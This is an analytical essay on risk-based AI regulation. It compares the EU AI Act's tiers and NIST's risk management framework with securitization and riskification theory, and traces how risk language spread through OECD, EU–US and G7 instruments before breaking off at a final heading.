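# Risk-based regulation of AI in international instruments, and whether it weakens restraint

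## What does it mean to regulate AI by risk?

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules where harm is more likely or would be worse. For AI this means few or no duties on a spam filter, many on software that helps to decide who gets a job, and a ban on a small number of uses that legislators will not tolerate. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026. According to its preamble, which the European Commission's *Recital 26* reproduces, lawmakers meant to fit the "type and content" of the rules to the "intensity and scope of the risks". That aim reflects the principle of proportionality, that a rule should burden people no more than its purpose requires. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, used similar language in its voluntary guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management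 Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

### Probability and severity

The Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. The Act's own word is "combination", which leaves the arithmetic open. The simplest version is multiplication:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred and 100,000 people apply, the expected harm is 1,000 wrongful rejections. If another system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten million people, the expected harm is ten deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary machines cause. That average does not show that nobody would die in almost every year, or that the loss would be beyond repair if the accident happened. The two probabilities also rest on different evidence. An auditor can find the first by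 counting rejections, but the second is a matter of judgement because no such accident has ever happened. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says that poorly understood AI risks are difficult to measure, and that failing to measure a risk does not show it to be either high or low.

Regulating by risk also requires deciding which harms to count. *Risk levels of AI systems*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, includes physical, psychological, social and economic damage. The American list is being revised for political reasons. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

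### Food, banks and pacemakers

Regulating by risk predates AI. In the 1960s the American food company Pillsbury, working with NASA on meals for astronauts, developed a method of finding the steps in production where contamination could enter and controlling those steps, instead of relying on inspection of the finished food. EU law now requires most food businesses to use procedures of this kind. The EU's general food law of 2002 defines risk much as the AI Act does, as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect.

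Bank supervisors adopted another form of the idea in the Basel accord of 1988, which required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by assumed risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted half, and a loan to the government of a rich country usually counted for nothing. Because the weights were set by category, a loan to a sound company required the same capital as a loan to a shaky one. The same weakness appears wherever regulators sort by category instead of assessing each case.

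The AI Act most closely resembles product safety law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an official guide to the Act, traces its method of classification to that law. The EU divides medical devices, for example, into classes by risk. The maker of a simple bandage can declare that it meets the rules, but an outside body must check a pacemaker. Under both the Act and the device rules, a product's class depends on its intended purpose.

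### Four systems in four tiers

A risk tier is a legal category that carries a fixed set of duties or a ban. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the AI Act's four tiers for AI systems as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk.

A spam filter belongs in the lowest risk tier of the EU AI Act. Its maker has no particular obligations under the Act, though regulators encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

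A customer-service chatbot usually falls under limited risk, where the duties concern transparency. Users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a company that builds the chatbot into a high-risk system must meet these transparency duties as well as the heavier duties for high-risk systems.

CV-screening software is high-risk under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Before selling such a tool, the provider must set up a system for managing risks, check data quality, document how the tool works, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must then show that the tool meets the legal requirements through a conformity assessment, which providers of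 recruitment software carry out themselves, and register the tool in a public EU database. An employer who uses the tool must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision with legal effects.

Not all software that processes CVs falls in this tier. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tool that presents recruiters with a list of the "top 5 candidates", which is high-risk even if the recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, because this is a narrow task with no material influence on who gets the job. Software that helps candidates improve their own CVs is not on the list of high-risk uses at all.

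These duties do not bind anyone yet. European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers need, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the rules. They will apply to the listed uses, including CV screening, from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

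Social scoring is in the top risk tier, and the EU has banned it since February 2025. It is one of nine prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A bank's credit score is ordinarily a high-risk use and remains lawful.

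A program that ranks emails and one that ranks applicants may use the same technique but fall into different tiers because they have different purposes. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Nobody measures a particular product's probability of harm before assigning it to a tier. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports that scholars find the sorting largely static because a system's tier depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether the Act is "risk-based". His objections include its closed categories, its limited use of empirical evidence and its failure to weigh risks against benefits. The European Commission defends the method because it provides legal certainty. A firm can read the list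 to find its product's tier, which it could not do if every product needed its own estimate of harm.

### Managing risk inside an organisation

People also use "risk-based" to describe risk management inside companies and public bodies. This is a repeated cycle of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks, usually run by the organisation that creates them. The general standard is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, which describes risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". It ties risk to an organisation's objectives, so risks include opportunities as well as dangers, and a company that follows it may count a missed market as a risk alongside an injured customer.

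NIST's framework adapts this tradition to AI through four functions. Take the employer with the CV-screening tool again.

- Govern covers the whole organisation. Managers write policies, train staff, decide who answers for mistakes and settle how much risk they will accept.
- Map sets out the context. Staff record what the tool is for, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect might be. By the end they should know enough for a first "go/no-go decision" on whether to build or use it.
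- Measure is the testing. The employer might compare rejection rates for men and women, before the tool goes into use and regularly afterwards.
- Manage turns the findings into action. The employer spends money and staff time on the most serious problems, decides whether to go ahead, and prepares to switch the tool off if it fails.

Organisations can take the functions in almost any order and need not adopt every part. More importantly, NIST does not set how much risk an organisation may accept. It defines risk tolerance as the organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and says the organisation should define a reasonable limit where no law or professional rule sets one. Two employers could therefore follow the framework, find the same bias in the same tool, and make opposite decisions about using it.

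For systems in the high-risk tier, EU law makes the risk management cycle a duty rather than advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must run a continuous process throughout the system's life. They must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what they cannot eliminate, and then inform the users. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had called for reduction "as far as possible", which is more demanding. The final text requires that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not say by whom. In the first instance the provider decides, and the provider has a product to sell. Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That restriction makes sense for a recruitment tool,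 whose maker cannot end discrimination throughout the labour market, but it is less reassuring for a danger that no known design would reduce.

The two kinds of risk-based rule therefore differ in who judges the risk. Under tiered rules, legislators judge it in public, for a whole class of uses, before any particular product exists. Under risk-management rules, the organisation judges its own system case by case. It has much better information about that system than legislators do, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

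### Other ways to control a dangerous technology

Both methods depend on someone being able to estimate harm. Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. EU food law expressly allows authorities to take provisional measures while they wait for better evidence, if an assessment points to a possible danger to health and the science remains uncertain. Supporters value precaution because proof may arrive only when the damage occurs. Critics usually object that almost any new technology could conceivably do serious harm, so strict precaution would block useful technologies along with dangerous ones.

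Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine in the EU until an authority has reviewed the evidence and agreed. A CV-screening tool also goes through a conformity assessment, but no official has to approve it before it goes on sale. Under liability, people may act as they like but must pay for the damage they cause, which gives them a reason to take care without any regulator having to predict the harm. Liability works best when a court can trace the damage and the defendant can afford to pay for it, and it offers little protection against a disaster that would cost more than any company's assets. A ban forbids the activity whatever safeguards the provider offers.

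Real laws mix these tools. The AI Act bans practices in its top risk tier, and liability law still applies alongside it. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* finds both precaution and proportionality in the controls that apply before a product is sold, including the duty to anticipate foreseeable misuse. Still, most systems are permitted by default, with conditions that become stricter as the estimated risk rises.

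### Frontier models and the question of restraint

That starting point is easy to defend for hiring software but more contentious for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, and the EU regulates them under separate rules from the four tiers. The European Commission warns that the most advanced models could enable chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks, or could escape human control. At the extreme, these are catastrophic risks, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

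One response is to make the models safer to use. Another is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing the development or deployment of a system. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The EU's four tiers are of little use in meeting such a demand, because they apply to systems that someone sells or uses, and the Act does not cover research and development before release.

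Risk management can include a halt to development. While NIST was still drafting its framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drew attention to AI events with catastrophic consequences for whole societies. In the finished framework, NIST says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This instruction counts against any claim that risk language leaves no room for restraint. But it is voluntary, the developer decides when it applies, and the halt ends once the risk is under control.

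Critics argue that risk-based regulation makes catastrophic danger look like routine compliance. If the rules require the same steps for the possible loss of human control as for bias in a hiring tool (an assessment, a mitigation plan and sign-off on the residual risk), the debate shifts from whether to build a system to how to document it. A call to delay or forgo the system can then seem disproportionate before anyone has answered the arguments for it.

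## How does treating AI as a risk differ from treating it as a threat?

Whether risk language makes restraint look disproportionate depends partly on how people use the word "risk". A health minister who calls a drug a risk may be about to withdraw it, add a warning to the packet, or explain why patients should keep taking it. Security scholars use the term securitization when a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. They use riskification when a speaker presents it as conditions that could lead to harm and that call for a long-term programme of governance. A third category is normal politics, in which people trade harms against other goods, and much of what governments call risk-based regulation may belong there.

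### Threats and exceptional measures

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), arguing that an issue comes to count as a security matter only once somebody presents it as one. A political leader tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a referent object (the thing said to need protection) and that there is no time for the usual procedures. If the audience agrees, the leader gains legitimacy for measures that would normally be out of bounds, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Scholars in this tradition call such a claim a speech act because making it changes the situation, as making a promise does.

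Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a danger persuaded people, not that the danger is real. A government can securitize a harmless minority while ignoring an approaching epidemic. Most scholars of securitization are suspicious of it because it shifts power from democratic procedures to political executives and security agencies. The referent object is usually a state, but it can be larger. Buzan and Wæver call it "macrosecuritization" when one overarching danger, such as a threat to all of humanity, organises many smaller security claims.

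### Corry's alternative

Some scholars later concluded that risk had become the new security. They argued that talk of risk let governments make exceptional measures permanent and use them against merely potential dangers. Olaf Corry disagreed in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), arguing that risk politics is not a kind of securitization and has "its own advantages and dangers".

In Corry's account, politicians who speak of threats deal with the direct causes of harm, while those who speak of risks deal with the conditions that make harm possible. A storm surge, for example, directly causes a flood. Houses on low ground, blocked drains and the lack of a warning system help turn the surge into a disaster. Corry calls politics aimed at such conditions "second-order" security and says it promotes long-term precautionary governance.

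*Fortifying Digital Europe*, Lingevičius's (2025) doctoral dissertation on EU policy, sets out the three elements of Corry's model: a referent object, conditions of possibility for harm, and a governance programme. When applied to an AI danger, each element differs from its counterpart in securitization.

### One danger in two versions

Suppose a minister worries that someone will use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. The minister could securitize the issue by saying, "Terrorists are using these models to build a pathogen. We must take the models offline tonight." Or the minister could riskify it by saying, "Anyone can now buy a model that guides laboratory work, and some DNA suppliers do not check their orders. Together these make an attack possible, so we need permanent controls on both."

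In both versions the population is the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. The minister who speaks of terrorists wants to defend the population as it is, while the one who speaks of DNA suppliers has to govern it, because its safety depends partly on its own characteristics, such as how quickly its hospitals would notice an outbreak. Corry calls this kind of referent object a "governance-object".

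The two approaches also describe the danger differently. Terrorists are a threat because they plan attacks, and the minister can hope to defeat them. Risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as a capable model and an unscreened DNA order, which exist whether or not anyone is planning an attack. Even a company that sells the model to thousands of honest biologists contributes to these conditions.

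An emergency order suits an enemy who may strike tomorrow, and it can lapse once the police have made their arrests. Conditions do not go away like that, so the minister needs a governance programme of laws, tests, monitoring and institutions that lasts for years. The programme aims to manage and reduce the danger, without expecting to eliminate it. Riskification avoids the drama of an emergency but still allows restraint, since such a programme could still forbid a company to release a model.

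### Normal politics

A minister could also treat the issue as an ordinary question of weighing harms and benefits: "These models speed up vaccine research. Controls on them should go no further than the benefits justify." Here nobody's survival is at stake, and the possible harm is one consideration among several. Most policy on schools or roads is made this way.

The comparison below follows a table that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted from work on climate policy by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The last row adds the biological example.

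| | Securitization | Riskification | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | An existential threat to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that officials can measure and adjust |
| What they aim to do | Defend against an outside danger | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit overall |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
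| AI and biological weapons | Take models offline by emergency order | Limit models' abilities in biology and screen DNA orders | Weigh the cost of controls against faster research |

Riskification, in Corry's sense, justifies precaution. The table therefore suggests that a "risk-based approach" that lets most systems through and adjusts the rules to suit industry may be normal politics in the vocabulary of risk rather than riskification. This concern differs from that of critics who contrast risk language with threat language, who often treat the loss of urgency as the main problem.

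### A test for telling them apart

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose regulators score models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help someone to make a pathogen. Experts believe that serious danger begins at about 80, but they could be wrong by 15 points. A regulator who wants a safety margin subtracts the possible error:

limit = estimated danger level − possible error = 80 − 15 = 65

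A model that scores 70 stays off the market, however much money it would earn, even though it is probably below the danger level. If the experts became less sure and thought they could be wrong by 30 points, the limit would fall to 50.

A regulator engaged in normal politics makes a different calculation:

net benefit = expected benefit − expected harm

If the model would bring €200 million in benefits and its expected harm is €50 million, this regulator allows it, perhaps with conditions. Greater uncertainty need not change the decision, because expected harm is an average, which can stay the same while the range of possible outcomes widens. Both regulators could truthfully call their method risk-based.

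Riskification, normal politics and securitization differ in what the rules require when the evidence is inconclusive and the system is valuable. If the developer must hold the system back no matter how much it would earn, the rules are precautionary, and riskification is the better description. If the developer may go ahead until someone proves harm, or if large enough benefits outweigh the danger, the issue is being handled as normal politics. If the government may step outside its ordinary procedures and act at once, it has securitized the issue.

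The EU's AI Act is only partly precautionary. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and cannot use a product's profits to justify doing less. Ebers criticises this failure to weigh risks against benefits, but by this test it is a sign of precaution. However, legislators first had to decide which uses counted as high-risk, and at that stage they could weigh benefits freely. The American NIST framework is also only partly precautionary. NIST instructs organisations to halt development where catastrophic risks are present, but otherwise leaves them to decide how much risk their own objectives justify.

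In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) place the three kinds of politics on a scale, with normal policymaking at one end, securitization at the other and degrees of riskification between them. They look at the language people use, who handles the issue and which policy tools those people adopt. Vulnerability monitoring, risk modelling and use of the precautionary principle all suggest riskification. By this standard, a government that warns of catastrophe but offers developers only voluntary advice has changed its language more than its policy.

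One policy can also contain more than one kind of politics. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) found signs of riskification in how the Netherlands deals with water, but not in how it deals with heat stress and drought. It therefore makes sense to apply the test separately to each part of an AI law, because the result may differ between a ban, a duty to assess risks and an exemption for small firms.

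Treating an issue as a risk rather than a threat, known as riskification, does not guarantee bold policy. Precaution is part of the definition of riskification, but officials can still turn it into routine. Barquet and colleagues used documents, interviews and workshops to study how Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen prepare for floods and other effects of climate change. They concluded that riskification had depoliticised the issue in all four cities, and that technocratic programmes with little urgency may hinder the larger changes the cities need.

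### How EU officials chose the risks

Lingevičius offers the fullest application of Corry's framework to AI. He studied 75 documents that EU institutions published between April 2018, when the European Commission issued its first communication on AI, and August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. Between May 2023 and February 2024, he also interviewed 11 people, including officials from six EU institutions and outside experts who had helped shape the policy. About a fifth of those he approached agreed. He coded the material using categories from the theory and others that emerged as he read. He added a fourth element, international engagement, to Corry's three because EU institutions present AI as a matter of global competition and leadership.

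He identified two referent objects, fundamental rights and the democratic political system. Neither is a territory or a state, the usual objects of security policy. The conditions of possibility for harm were intrusion into people's lives, discrimination, and the prospect that machines might act autonomously. The governance programme consisted of human oversight, regulation, assessments and new institutions. In his reading, a concern to keep humans in control of decisions and technology subordinate to them connects these elements.

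Lingevičius's interviews also show how the EU settled its risk tiers. A Commission official told him that sorting AI by risk was not scientific but "a political exercise based on some assumptions". A representative from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, recalled "a lot of lobbying" over which uses belonged in which category. Two members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, linked the approach to keeping Europe competitive. One of them nevertheless called it "science-based", and several EU documents refer to objective criteria or a solid methodology. Lingevičius argues that such claims give the tiers more legitimacy than an open statement of political preferences would.

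The ranking can be political and still be right. Evidence can show how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but not how many wrongful rejections a society should tolerate. Elected legislators have a better claim than most to make that judgement. The same political process could also have produced stricter tiers.

The Commission official also said that the Commission began with safety and fundamental rights because its evidence showed that the risk was "most real" there, and that it "did not include hypothetical things at this stage". Corry's riskification concerns harms that have not happened and may never happen. A policy that starts by excluding hypothetical harms is less precautionary than its vocabulary suggests, and the concern with competitiveness is also a sign of normal politics. However, the official was describing the starting point for the tiers, and the final Act has separate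 rules for general-purpose models that address more speculative dangers.

Lingevičius did not set out to test this. He compares riskification with securitization and has no separate category for normal politics, so he describes the whole policy as riskification. He also warns that discourse analysis does not uncover people's real motives, and he did not expect his interviewees to supply facts. Their comments are good evidence of how insiders understood the process but weaker evidence of what lobbyists achieved.

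### Risk and threat in American speech

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did allow for normal politics. They collected 25 speech acts about AI, including reports, executive orders, public statements and news articles, from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two media outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

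The code "risk" appeared 1,135 times and the code "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" accompanied "risk" in 66 cases and "threat" in 7, which is about three times as often for "risk" after adjusting for how common each code was. "Militarization" accompanied "risk" 27 times and "threat" 11 times, which makes the adjusted rates almost equal. Talk of regulation is thus a fairly good sign of risk language in this material, but talk of military matters hardly distinguishes risk language from threat language.

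The contrast is clearer between individual documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codes and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the commission referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions: a security commission looks for adversaries, while a White House that works through civilian departments looks for things to regulate. They also considered whether it depended on the president, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to decide. Only two of the 25 speech acts counted as normal politics, including a 2024 speech by the secretary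 of state, Antony Blinken, about AI and sustainable development.

They therefore recommend risk language over threat language. They argue that threat language encourages governments to bypass ordinary decision-making and makes rival states less willing to cooperate. Risk language lets governments take AI's dangers seriously without a permanent sense of emergency, which should make international agreements easier. They acknowledge that risk language can also spread a vague, constant insecurity and make people accept danger as normal. They hope AI will eventually move from risk politics into normal politics.

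The recommendation may be sensible, but it does not follow from the coding. The authors measured how people talked about AI and did not compare what happened after governments used each kind of language. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has an interest in long-term policy on such dangers. Their hope for normal politics also has a drawback they do not discuss. By their own definitions, a government that moved AI from risk politics into normal politics would give up the case for safety margins and start trading harms against benefits.

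They concede that a system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. If so, speaking only of risk makes controls that strong harder to achieve. Other rules, such as requiring developers to report how they train and test large models, fit easily into normal politics, and drug companies and airlines already follow similar ones.

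Threat language does not reliably lead to restraint, because the threat a speaker has in mind may be a rival who could build AI first rather than the technology itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Its members saw China as the threat and faster AI development as part of the defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that such rivalry could make states less cautious, or even tempt one to attack a rival's data centres before that rival gains a decisive lead.

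Counting words also has limits because governments can use the same words for different purposes. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

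Their method supports looking beyond the word "risk", but it cannot replace the test. They assume from the start that all three governments have securitized AI, and they do not compare risk language with threat language. A network of neighbouring words also cannot show whether a regulator has left a safety margin.

### When the two logics mix

Many speakers combine the language of threat and risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat language because it concerns humanity's survival and implies urgency. However, the signatories used the word "risk", named no enemy and asked for no emergency powers. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, warned in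 Beijing in 2024 of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count that as risk language because the scientists proposed to address the danger through research and international governance. The two statements describe much the same danger and differ clearly only in their remedies.

Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, observe that politicians describe climate change in apocalyptic terms but rarely take exceptional measures. They usually respond with piecemeal, technical risk management. Methmann and Rothe argue that the apocalyptic language makes this routine response possible by giving it importance and legitimacy. If they are right, threat and risk are parts of one process, and anyone who studies them separately will miss how they work together. Warnings of extinction from AI might likewise help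 to justify a system of assessments and reports that no one would design for a danger of that size.

Corry gives three reasons for distinguishing risk politics from threat politics. First, if every serious danger that officials manage counts as securitized, the word no longer distinguishes the exceptional politics that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde used it to describe. Second, treating risk politics as a diluted form of threat politics hides its distinct logic, which includes a focus on underlying conditions and a preference for long-term precaution. Third, without a clear idea of either, it is hard to say what normal politics is.

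These reasons hold despite the objection, because Methmann and Rothe themselves need the distinction between risk and threat to describe apocalyptic language that ends in risk management. Their work does rule out the assumption that each document has a single logic. A government may speak of AI as a threat in its speeches, promise precaution in the preamble to a law, and trade safety against growth in the operative clauses, which are the part that determines whether a developer has to hold a system back.

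## How did risk language spread between international instruments?

Between 2019 and 2026, governments wrote risk language into most of the main international texts on AI. The wording of these texts only partly supports the common explanation that other bodies copied the risk tiers from the EU and the risk management cycle from NIST. Diplomats may adopt the tiers, the management cycle, or only the adjective "risk-based", which doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

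### The OECD's sentence on risk management

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019. In the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, governments asked everyone who builds or operates AI to apply a "systematic risk management approach" throughout a system's life. They named privacy, digital security, safety and bias as the risks to address. The principles describe this management cycle but contain no tiers, and the words "risk-based" do not appear. They are not legally binding, but the G20 drew on them for its own AI principles a month later.

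The sentence came nine months before the European Commission's first plan for an AI law and more than three years before NIST's framework. It also had precedents inside the OECD. The preamble cites an earlier OECD recommendation on managing digital security risk, as well as the organisation's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Since 2011 those guidelines have asked companies to carry out "risk-based due diligence", which means looking for harm their business might cause and dealing with the worst first. OECD officials therefore knew both the risk management cycle and the term "risk-based" before they wrote anything about AI.

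When the OECD revised the principles in May 2024, it moved the sentence from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. It added human rights, labour rights and intellectual property to the list of risks, and asked organisations to work with their suppliers and users. A new clause calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. This allows for withdrawing a system already in use, but governments still added no risk tiers and no list of systems that nobody should build.

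### How the EU arrived at tiers

The tiers have a separate, mostly European history. In June 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group advised the Commission to distinguish classes of risk. In October Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed rules on algorithms that would become stricter as the potential for damage rose. Harmless applications would need no special controls, and those with unacceptable potential for damage would face a full or partial ban, according to a press release from the German data protection commissioner (BfDI, *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection*, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the German body wanted an EU-wide law based on its recommendations, and expected the idea to spread as German privacy rules had.

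The European Commission cited the German plan's "five-level risk-based system of regulation" in its White Paper on AI of February 2020 to warn that separate national schemes could fragment the European market. Its own plan had only two levels. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a listed sector, such as healthcare, and in a way likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but usually not the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission argued that this "risk-based approach" would keep regulation proportionate and, in particular, spare small firms an excessive burden.

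By April 2021, the White Paper's two levels of risk had become four tiers in the proposed AI Act. Clifford Chance's *The Future of AI Regulation in Europe and Its Global Impact* (2021) summarises the proposal, in which the tiers ranged from bans to voluntary compliance. The four tiers are closer to the German plan than to the White Paper. The resemblance suggests influence but does not prove it, because the expert group had also recommended classes of risk, and EU product law already had them.

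The proposal also required providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management cycle, which the Commission evidently adapted from the EU's own product safety law. The Commission described risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that needs "regular systematic updating", and the same phrases appear in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation predates both the OECD principles and NIST's framework.

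### The transatlantic roadmap and NIST's acknowledgements

The EU and the United States aligned their vocabularies through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for officials from both sides. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (December 2022) stated that "both parties are pursuing risk-based approaches". Its examples included the proposed AI Act and a draft of NIST's framework, so the term "risk-based" covered both a binding law with bans and voluntary guidance. The two sides acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures.

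The roadmap set up three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. It called for technical tools to "map, measure, manage, and govern AI risks", which are the four functions of NIST's draft. The two sides planned to share definitions, tests and a library of metrics, which either legal system could use without changing its rules. Neither side proposed that the United States adopt the EU's tiers.

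Even shared definitions worried some consumer advocates. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that officials might define key terms before legislators had voted on them. Too narrow a definition of "bias", for example, might miss kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses. According to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), Commission and NIST officials stressed at a public event on the roadmap that each side kept "full autonomy" and that the council would not write standards. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council the main channel for transatlantic coordination on AI but thought its impact was limited because it was non-binding. The advocates' concern was still reasonable, since legislators under time pressure may adopt a ready-made definition even if it isn't binding.

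NIST published the finished framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. NIST was unusually open about its sources. It adapted its description of an AI system from the OECD principles and an ISO standard, took its definition of "AI actors" from the OECD, and modified an OECD diagram of a system's life cycle. It adapted its account of risk from ISO 31000 and a US government circular, and its definition of risk tolerance from an ISO guide. These acknowledgements are among the clearest evidence of borrowing, and they show that NIST took risk language from earlier documents before passing any on.

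### Which of the Hiroshima Code's actions are risk management?

The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the EU also takes part. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on the most advanced AI systems. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) acknowledged "the need to manage risks" and welcomed a voluntary code for developers. The code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, asks developers to take eleven actions "in line with a risk-based approach".

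The table below separates the actions that belong to the risk management cycle from those that merely accompany it.

| Action for developers | Part of risk management? |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Yes, the core of the cycle |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Yes, monitoring |
| 3. Publish a system's abilities and limits | Partly, since it includes test results |
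| 4. Share information about incidents | Partly, since it informs later assessments |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Yes, governance |
| 6. Protect models, data and buildings | Yes, a safeguard based on assessed risks |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | No, a specific transparency measure |
| 8. Invest in research on reducing risks | Partly, since it may improve safeguards |
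| 9. Build AI for problems such as climate and health | No, a development goal |
| 10. Support international technical standards | No, a policy on standards |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Mostly no, though it includes reducing bias |

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) puts six actions (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11) under risk management and governance. It counts labels on AI-generated content and protection for copyright because these reduce particular harms, but by that standard almost any useful rule is risk management. Leaving those two out gives a narrower count of four. These still include actions 1 and 5, which organise the rest because a developer that follows them must decide which dangers to examine and what to do about them.

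The G7 code treats the most advanced AI systems as a separate class by covering only them, but it does not otherwise rank systems. Before listing the actions, the G7 told organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" and are therefore "not acceptable". This resembles the EU's top tier, but it covers development as well as use. The G7 named no prohibited system and gave no authority the power to decide when a risk is substantial, so each developer interprets the instruction for itself.

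The Code draws on several sources. It states that it builds on the OECD principles, and it repeats almost word for word their request for traceability in relation to "datasets, processes, and decisions made during" development. Its references to placing systems "on the market" use the vocabulary of EU product law. Much of its list of dangers matches the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from seven American AI companies in July 2023, so those companies had helped shape the list of risks that governments then asked them to manage. Both texts, for instance, include in a warning about cyberattacks the point that the same capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications".

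### Treaties, UN resolutions and newer guidance

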